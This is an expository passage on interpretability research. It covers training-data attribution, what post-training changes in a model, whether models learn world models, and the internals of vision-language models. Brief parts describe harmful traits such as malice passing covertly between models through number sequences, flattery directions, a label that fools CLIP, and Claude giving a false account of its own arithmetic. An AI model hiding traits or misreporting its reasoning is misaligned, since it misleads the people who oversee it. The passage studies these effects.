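### Tracing an output to its training data

If a model makes a false claim, its developer may want to know which training documents are responsible. For a single training step, there is a simple approximate answer. Training on passage $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on a test passage by

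$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla L_z$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. If the gradients for a training example $z$ and a test passage point in similar directions, training on $z$ improves the prediction of the passage. TracIn adds up the dot product of these two gradients over copies of the model saved during training.

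*Influence functions* answer a different question, namely how the finished model would change if passage $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_z$$

A negative value means that more weight on $z$ would lower the test loss. The matrix $H$ describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters change, and so accounts for the effect of all the other data. For the example model, $H$ would have about $4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that handles each weight matrix separately. For the example model's $W_1$, the approximation's main factors contain about 285 million numbers, while the corresponding part of $H$ would contain $4.5 \times 10^{15}$.

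This made the method possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, but the researchers still had to compute a new gradient for every passage they considered, so they could search only part of the training data. The most influential passages for small models often shared words with the test passage, while those for large models tended to share its theme. When the researchers reversed the order of two key phrases, the influence almost disappeared, which fits the reversal curse.

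Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model has to translate into Chinese a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog. One of the passages with the most influence is a clumsy translation of an article about a singer. It doesn't mention dogs or frisbees, so a search for matching words would have missed it.

The scores are still estimates of small changes near the finished model. They don't show what would happen if the developer left out a passage and retrained the model from scratch, especially since two training runs on the same data can end differently.

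*OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for matching text instead. For each part of an answer, it finds the longest stretch that appears word for word in the training data. In an answer about Celine Dion, for example, it can match the exact phrases about her birth and her Eurovision win. It uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Looking up a phrase in a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons, so users can get results within seconds. The index is huge, however, and building it requires the full training data, which outsiders don't have for most models. A match shows that the model could have copied the phrase, but the model may have produced the same words without that document. If there is no match, the data may still contain a paraphrase.

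Leaving data out and training again is the most convincing test of what the data contributes, but it takes by far the most compute. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. By the $6ND$ rule, each model took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. The models trained on filtered data lacked the targeted knowledge, and later fine-tuning could not easily bring it out. This shows what a whole category of documents contributes, but the contributions of single documents need not simply add up. Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can lead a model to memorise more of other people's.

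### What post-training changes

Researchers can compare copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning. In 2024 Prakash and colleagues located the circuit that Llama-7B uses to answer questions about which object is in which box, based on a description in the prompt. They found the same circuit in versions of the model fine-tuned on other tasks, including arithmetic. The fine-tuned models were better at the box task, and copying their activations into the original model improved its answers. In this case fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

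Such comparisons require a known circuit. To look for unexpected changes, researchers can train one dictionary on the activations of both models and search for entries that are active in only one of them. Barez and colleagues warn that this often gives false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an old feature so that it looks new, and some methods of training these dictionaries create differences that aren't in the models.

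A simpler approach is to track one direction in a model's activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) computed directions for traits such as flattery and malice from differences in average activations, much like the "cat" direction. How far a model moved along a direction during fine-tuning was closely related to how much of the trait it then showed. The researchers could also use the directions before training to flag data that was likely to produce the trait.

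The side effects of training can be hard to spot in the data. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features a training step would strengthen, and these included not only mathematics and pirate speech but also encouraging language and sentences that start with "So". Removing the pirate direction from the update doesn't work for long, because the model learns to represent the style another way.

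Reinforcement learning seems to make narrower changes than other fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that it altered only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters in the models they examined, though they counted very small changes as no change. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts at a problem has an 87 percent chance of solving it within 200 attempts, so reinforcement learning may mostly have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. A group at Nvidia trained for much longer and reported solutions that the original model never found. How much new ability reinforcement learning adds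 probably depends on the length and variety of the training.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. They called this effect *subliminal learning*. It also occurred with harmful traits, but generally not when the two models came from different base models.

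Their explanation starts from the shared parameters. Call these $\theta_0$ and suppose that the first model, the teacher, has moved a small distance to $\theta_0 + \delta$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the number prompts respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about $J\delta$. If the second model, the student, learns to imitate them under a squared-error penalty, its first step is $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

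$$\delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \delta) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The result applies to a small step from a common starting point, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass from teacher to student. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) later found that a small number of tokens account for most of the effect. A developer who trains one model on another's output can't determine what the model will learn just by reading that output.

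### Regular stages and lucky runs

There is good evidence that models learn in a regular order. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that models first learn frequent words and short phrases, then rarer words and grammatical links between words that are farther apart. According to Barez and colleagues, models learn the structure of language early and fast but accumulate facts slowly. Comparisons of training runs with different random seeds mostly find that similar abilities appear at similar stages, though some runs are exceptions.

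Goodfire's essay instead calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers can't tell what they will get beyond the scaling curves. Goodfire sells tools meant to change that, but chance does matter for abilities at the edge of what a model can learn. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, some smaller models learned the repetition task while others of the same size never did. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, though still at different times.

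Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this variation further in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Training a large model many times would cost too much, so they replaced the final attention layer and the output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random numbers and retrained the model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 percent of the data, nearly every run scored close to zero because the models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25 percent or more, which is the score for guessing. Above 20 percent, the models could use the format in every run. A model three times the size could use it in every run at 10 percent.

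The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so the scoring method didn't create it. The probability of learning the ability rose gradually with model size, but if a developer had trained only one model of each size, the ability might have seemed to appear at a definite size. The variation was mainly in a format, and the models were retrained from a shared starting point, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much luck affects the knowledge or reasoning of a model trained from scratch.

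These results are mostly compatible. The data and the size of the model largely determine the order of learning and the probability of acquiring an ability by a given point. When that probability is not close to zero or one, chance decides whether an individual run acquires the ability by then. Larger models are more reliable at any given task, but each also has new abilities that it may or may not acquire. No developer trains a frontier model repeatedly to find out which of these depended on chance.

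Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that the attention heads that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. A circuit diagram that is accurate for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

Forecasts of abilities have begun to improve. In 2024 Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared as they used more examples. From this trend they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability without fine-tuning. Signals from inside a model might give more warning, since recall circuits and the circles for addition both form before the behaviour changes. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers found nearly all such signals by looking back through saved copies of a model when they already knew the outcome. In a fair test,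 researchers would publish the signal and a predicted date for an ability during training, for several seeds, and count the false alarms as well as the successes.

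## Whether models learn coherent pictures of the world or separate shortcuts

The small network that learned addition modulo 113 ended up using a single method for all pairs of numbers. Large models learn about much messier subjects, such as cities, games and physics. Researchers disagree about whether a large model builds a coherent internal picture of a subject and answers from it, or combines many shortcuts that each work for some cases.

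OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that a network that learns to predict text is "learning a world model". In 2022, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay that quotes all three, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that if models have any internal models of the world, these are "not like ours". Her evidence is the strange pattern of their mistakes. In one test by researchers at Apple, every model did substantially worse on simple word problems when the text included an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and wrong answers can't show whether a model lacks a picture of the situation or has one and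 fails to use it.

### What counts as a world model

Testing for a world model requires first defining the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) define it as a set of possible states and a mapping $\phi$ that assigns a state to every input. For a taxi in Manhattan, the input $x$ is the list of directions so far, and the state $\phi(x)$ is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Many inputs can lead to the same state. On a regular grid, driving north and then east leads to the same corner as driving east and then north.

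A strict definition requires a model to have an internal state that meets three conditions:

1. It tracks the relevant facts, so that a researcher can read the true state $\phi(x)$ from the activations, even for new inputs.
2. It obeys the structure of the domain. If $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$, the model should allow the same continuations after $x$ as after $x'$. If the two states differ, its continuations should differ wherever the domain requires it.
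3. The model uses it, both for the task it was trained on and for new tasks that depend on the same facts.

A model can make good predictions without having a coherent picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

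### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show each disc's current colour, since later moves can flip it.

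In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. They also withheld all games that start with one particular move, a quarter of all possible games, and the model still made legal moves in them.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes made many errors, but probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work almost perfectly when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". To see why, let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$. A linear probe can only compute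 a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read $m$ but can't multiply it by $t$ to get the color.

Both teams also altered the board represented in the model's activations. When they flipped or erased a disc, the model switched to moves legal on the altered board but not on the real one. So the model uses this representation, at least for the task it was trained on.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic's objection that an expert could also find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, though nobody would say that the model understands them. They reply that simple linear probes can read Othello-GPT's board and that changing this board changes the model's moves. They add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in an arrangement that resembles the board. This last point is weaker, because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of the same arrangement when they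 probed random transformations of the moves.

In 2024 Lin and colleagues found shortcuts in the same model, such as a rule that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common near the end. Nanda's team had already noticed that the model relied less on its board in the last few moves. A large set of local rules can keep a board up to date if the rules cover every case, so these findings don't refute the earlier result. But they do mean that finding an accurate board in a model doesn't show that a compact procedure produced it.

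In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found similar representations of the board in newer and larger models. But Othello is a closed world, with 64 squares and no hidden information.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for more ordinary knowledge. They gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe explained about 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world not used to fit it. It did much worse for locations within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when artworks and news headlines appeared.

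These results are good evidence for tracking. They are weaker evidence for the other two conditions, because a probe can read a map that the model never uses. Texts also tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a model that only learned which names occur in similar texts would already place many of them roughly correctly. When the researchers fitted the probe without any places from a given country, its predictions for that country got worse. A good test of whether the model uses the map would be to change a town's location in the activations and check whether the model's answers about distances, routes and time zones all change to match.

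### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues tested structure directly, using records of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. None of the models was given the map itself.

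All three models produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new origin-destination pairs, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. Probes could usually tell which intersection the taxi had reached. The models looked excellent by the tests researchers had used on Othello-GPT.

The new tests compared pairs of partial routes. If both routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model should have accepted the same continuations after each. If they led to different states, it should have identified continuations that were possible from only one of them. The researchers also forced detours by occasionally replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the results in percent.

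| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 1% of turns replaced | Valid, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The "same continuations" test is strict because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair and counted a single disagreement as failure. If a model treated 98 percent of continuations the same way for both members of a pair, and the samples were independent, it would pass only 55 percent of the time. Even a score of 10 percent is compatible with agreement on about 93 percent of continuations.

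The failures after detours are harder to explain away. The training sequences for shortest routes contained about 41 tokens each, of which roughly 38 were directions. If test routes were about that long, replacing 1 percent of turns would put a detour in about 32 percent of them. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so nearly every route with a detour must have failed, although a driver with a map would have found another way.

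Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map on which each model's directions would be valid. Even for the model trained on random walks, they had to add impossible streets, including some that would have needed flyovers and some that were labelled northwest but ran east. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

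They then applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal moves. The model trained on random moves scored at least 98 percent on every measure of structure and kept playing legally whatever moves the researchers forced on it. The championship model never passed the test for equal positions, and only 5 percent of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10 percent of its moves.

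In both domains, the training data made a large difference. Good players and efficient drivers use only a small part of the possible moves and routes, and a model can imitate them by learning their habits. Random moves follow no habits and cover far more of the board or the city. The traffic model had as many parameters as the random-walk model and still did badly, so size alone can't explain the gap. Ordinary text resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because people write it for a purpose.

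The study also tested language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when it was given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, its answers about further statements were consistent in only 21 percent of cases. The highest score among the eight models on this test was 53 percent. All eight are now more than two years old, so these figures don't describe current systems.

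### Good orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict the paths of planets had also learned the force that explains them. Kepler could predict where a planet would go because he knew that orbits are ellipses, but it was Newton who explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The researchers then fine-tuned it on small amounts of data about the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

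$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that represented the planets in these terms should have needed only a few examples. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

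The comparison model had an advantage, though. A planet's own mass cancels out of the equation for its path when the sun is much heavier, so the planet's positions reveal very little about its mass. Even a model that had learned gravity perfectly would have had trouble with the $m_1$ in the formula. But it should still have got the dependence on distance right, and the tested model didn't.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never fully did. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the trained token vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A model that can't represent distance accurately is unlikely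 to learn a law that depends on it.

Liu and colleagues gave their models plain numbers instead and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the models learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The models that saw more positions, which resembled Kepler more than Newton, were also more accurate when predicting further ahead.

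This is strong evidence that the input format and the length of context affect what a model represents. It is weaker evidence that the two-position model discovered Newton's law. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{before}} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. Any model that predicts the next position accurately from the last two must therefore compute something very close to the acceleration, and in this simplified set-up the force is the same thing. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so nobody knows whether their model would use the force for anything else.

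The orbit study also tested whether training on Othello helps a transformer learn new facts about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models on arbitrary yes-or-no labels for board positions and measured whether they gave identical positions the same answer. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one that started from random parameters scored 0.71. The trained one was worse at telling different positions apart (0.62 against 0.84). When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The model seems to have learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

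### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the same attribution graphs they had applied to the Dallas prompt. They found several paths working at the same time. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. If the estimate had been 88, the same method would have given 85, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

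When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a one. Claude presumably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do them. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

The last-digit path is narrow, but Claude also uses it in text that contains no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a list of references, where Claude had to work out a journal volume's year of publication from the volume number.

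In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues described the way several language models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They used activation patching to find the parts of the models that matter for arithmetic, then examined the neurons there. About 1.5 percent of the neurons in each layer were enough for most of the performance. Many responded to a simple pattern, such as one number lying within a certain range or the result having a certain last digit, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron computed the sum, but the correct answer scored highest because more of these neurons raised its score than that of any other answer.

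The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 suggests a tidier method. The representation of a number $a$ is close to a linear function of

$$\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

with one circle for each $T$. The models add by combining angles, much as the small network did. On the circle with $T = 10$, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 is therefore at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Added together, they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, each unit is only 3.6 degrees, so a slightly inaccurate reading gives the sum's approximate size but not its last digit.

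Both accounts therefore need one component for the last digit and another for the size, and they may partly describe the same computation. A neuron that reads the circle with $T = 10$ would look like a last-digit heuristic if researchers examined it in isolation. The accounts differ on whether one general method coordinates the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish exactly how the models get from the positions of the two numbers to the position of their sum, the step that would settle this. Researchers could test this by rotating one number's position on the circle by the same angle in thousands of different sums. The last digit should always shift by the same amount if one general method is at work, but only in some ranges of numbers if the models use separate heuristics.

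### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley think gradient descent, the usual training method, may be the problem. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they compared small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its brightness or colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

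The two kinds of network produced nearly identical images but worked very differently inside. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one parameter might open the mouth or close an eye while the face stayed symmetrical. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The researchers call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it handles things that belong together, such as the two sides of a face, separately. They also call it *entangled*, because things that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, which could limit how well they generalise, learn new things and produce original ideas.

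One objection is that these networks are tiny and each learns a single picture. Training a network to draw one skull doesn't reward it for being able to open the mouth, so nothing pushes it to represent mouths in general. A language model has to handle millions of different situations with the same parameters, which favours parts it can reuse. The network that learned addition modulo 113 was also trained by gradient descent, and it replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Still, the skull shows that a badly organised network can produce a correct output. How often large models are organised that way is an open question, and Kumar and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis.

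### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model can understand some things in some ways without understanding everything it gets right. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different forms in which one thing appears. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is an example.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. It can be static, as in the recall of stored facts, or dynamic, as when Othello-GPT updates its board after every move.
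- *Principled understanding* replaces a list of cases with a rule that generates them, as in addition modulo 113.

The philosophers find examples of all three kinds but do not conclude that models usually rely on them. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised text to general rules, with little central control. For example, in studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows an argument's form. Other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible and can outweigh this circuit, so the model may reject a valid argument because its premises are absurd.

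For this reason, Beckmann and Queloz think people should be careful about trusting a model even when it has the right mechanism. When a person explains a rule and applies it correctly several times, others can reasonably expect them to keep applying it. But a model may follow the rule in one case and a shortcut in the next, and both answers may look the same.

They also distinguish rules a model learned in training from rules it works out when it meets a new kind of problem, and they think models are weaker at working out new rules. Their evidence is ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Models have since become much better at these puzzles, but a correct answer doesn't show whether a model represents the rule as a whole or assembles the answer from fragments.

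### Whether the two sides are testing the same thing

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks and training data. A short rule is enough to describe addition but not a city map. Models trained on random Othello moves or random routes through Manhattan learned more of the underlying structure than models trained on skilled play or efficient routes. Because the results in these cases depend on the task and the data, it makes little sense to ask whether transformers in general learn world models.

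Scale could also matter, but there is little evidence either way. The largest model in the taxi study had 1.5 billion parameters, and the orbit model had fewer than a tenth as many. Larger models learn from far more varied data, which could make a coherent picture more useful to them, but they also have room for many more shortcuts. The work on places and arithmetic used larger models, but mostly to look for particular representations rather than to test how consistently a model uses them.

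Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Researchers who find world models usually read a state from the activations, change it and check the model's next answer. Those who find shortcuts compare different routes to the same state, force the model to take detours or teach it a new task. A model can pass the probing tests and fail the others, as the taxi models did. Othello models trained on random moves can also pass the route and detour tests, but in the orbit study, training on the game didn't help a transformer learn new facts about the board.

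A decisive experiment would run both kinds of test on one large model. Researchers could describe an invented town's streets, shops and opening hours in the prompt, then find the activations that represent where a particular shop is. They would move the shop with a single edit to those activations, leaving the prompt unchanged, and ask many questions about it, such as how to get there, what is next door, which buses stop nearby, and whether someone could reach it before it closes. They would also close a street halfway along a route, and fine-tune the model on a new property that depends only on location, such as which shops are in a flood zone.

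If one change altered all the answers consistently, including those for the new property, the model would have a single picture of the town and use it. If the route changed but the neighbours and bus stops stayed the same, the model would have separate mechanisms that happen to agree in ordinary use. The edits that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but didn't change its answers about what logically follows, point towards separate mechanisms, though they altered stored facts rather than a situation described in the prompt. The experiment should also include towns with irregular streets and unusual rules, since a model could answer questions about a typical town from what it knows about towns in general.

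## What is known about vision-language models

A photograph must be converted into a list of vectors before a language model can process it. Developers do this conversion in different ways, and their choice affects what researchers can later find inside the model.

### How a picture gets into a model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into one vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into another of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. In each training step, the encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs, and the training program scales every vector to length one and takes the dot product $s_{ij}$ of every picture $i$ with every caption $j$. The loss is

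$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when each picture matches its own caption better than any other caption in the batch. The right-hand term is small when each caption matches its own picture better than any other picture. Training a model to make both terms small is called *contrastive training*. The number $\tau$ is also learned and ends up around 0.01, so a caption whose dot product is 0.05 higher than another's counts as about 148 times as likely. To classify a picture with CLIP, someone writes captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one that matches the picture best.

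Adding the same amount to every dot product leaves CLIP's loss unchanged, because the top and bottom of each fraction are multiplied by the same factor. Training therefore does little to bring pictures and captions into the same part of the space. In 2022 Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's picture vectors and caption vectors lie in two separate, narrow cones, and called the distance between them the *modality gap*. A photo of a dog is usually closer to a photo of something else than to the words "a photo of a dog". Newer encoders keep the basic idea of CLIP but change the loss. The lecture slides *CLIP → SigLIP 2* (Xia and Liu, 2026) trace these changes to SigLIP 2, whose loss treats whether each picture and caption match as a separate yes-or-no question.

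CLIP can't write, so a VLM that answers in sentences also needs a language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of open VLMs, in which a small network called a projector connects an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5, for example, cuts a 336-by-336-pixel picture into 576 square patches. The encoder computes a vector for each patch, and the projector converts it into a vector the same length as the language model's word vectors. These 576 *visual tokens* go into the prompt, normally before the question. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the visual tokens then can't depend on the question, because tokens can only attend to earlier ones.

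Some developers train one model on text and pictures from the start. Meta's Chameleon (2024) converts a picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192, and a single transformer learns to predict both these and ordinary text tokens, so it can produce pictures as well as read them. Ansuini, Basile and colleagues report in *Geometry, Topology and Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Scale AI Models* that in some VLMs all information from the picture passes through a few "narrow gate" tokens, while in others it spreads gradually. In the underlying study, Serra and colleagues found the bottleneck in Chameleon, at the token that marks the end of the picture. In models made by adding pictures to a finished language model, the information spread gradually. Google has said that it trains Gemini on several kinds of data from the start, but outsiders can't check which pattern Gemini follows.

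### Inside the image encoder

In 2021 Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to pictures of the written word "spider". Another responds to photographs and drawings of Donald Trump and to his written name. The researchers called these *multimodal neurons*.

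"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also showed that a written label can make CLIP misidentify an object. CLIP correctly identified a Granny Smith apple with a probability of 86 percent, but with a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to the apple, it gave "iPod" 99.7 percent. If a neuron responds to a thing and to its written name in much the same way, later layers can't use that neuron to tell them apart. The experiment is five years old and used a model without a language model attached, so it doesn't show how often a label would cause a current VLM to misidentify an object.

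Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) took CLIP's image vector apart. The encoder is a transformer, so its final vector is a sum of what its components wrote:

$$x = \sum_{\ell,\,h,\,p} c_{\ell,h,p} + \text{other terms}$$

Here $c_{\ell,h,p}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ contributes from patch $p$. Text descriptions have vectors in the same space, so the researchers could search a prepared list for the descriptions that best account for one head's contributions. Most of the direct contributions came from attention heads in the last few layers, and many heads had recognisable roles, such as representing colour, shape, number or location. Removing heads that respond to the background made the model less likely to identify a bird by its surroundings. Ansuini and colleagues report that giving more weight to specialised heads improves performance without full fine-tuning. But the sum covers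 only direct contributions, so it reveals little about the earlier layers that supply these heads with information.

Sparse autoencoders work on image encoders too. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) trains them on encoders such as CLIP and argues that the autoencoders' features are better suited to interpretation and control than the encoders' own units. It scores each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, as measured by a second image encoder. This makes the scoring automatic, but it favours units that respond to things that look alike. The Spider-Man neuron would probably score badly, because the costume and the printed word it responds to look almost nothing alike.

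The most detailed account of a vision encoder is of DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without captions. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for it and checked which ones different tasks rely on. Separating objects from their background relies on entries for boundaries, and estimating depth relies on three groups of cues that work with a single picture. Classification relies partly on "Elsewhere" entries. An entry of this kind for rabbits is active only if the picture contains a rabbit, and then everywhere except on the rabbit. Someone who looked only at where it is active would mistake it for a grass detector.

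Fel and colleagues also doubt that directions are the right units. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output always lies within the region those vectors enclose, and the outputs of a layer's heads are added together. In their example, one head might place a patch near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours and a third near "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a landmark such as "rabbit", and pushing activations far enough along a "rabbit" direction would take them outside anything the model normally computes. Attention guarantees the averaging but not that the landmarks are few or meaningful, for which the researchers offer only what they call empirical signals. Fel, who has since moved to Goodfire, said in Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'* that we can see inside a vision model but "we just don't know what it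 means yet."

### When a visual token becomes readable

A visual token has no entry in the language model's vocabulary, but researchers can decode it into words with the *logit lens*, which treats activations as if they were the model's final output. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA and found that, in the late layers, tokens covering an object often decode to the object's name or something more specific. They found this surprising because visual tokens aren't trained to predict words.

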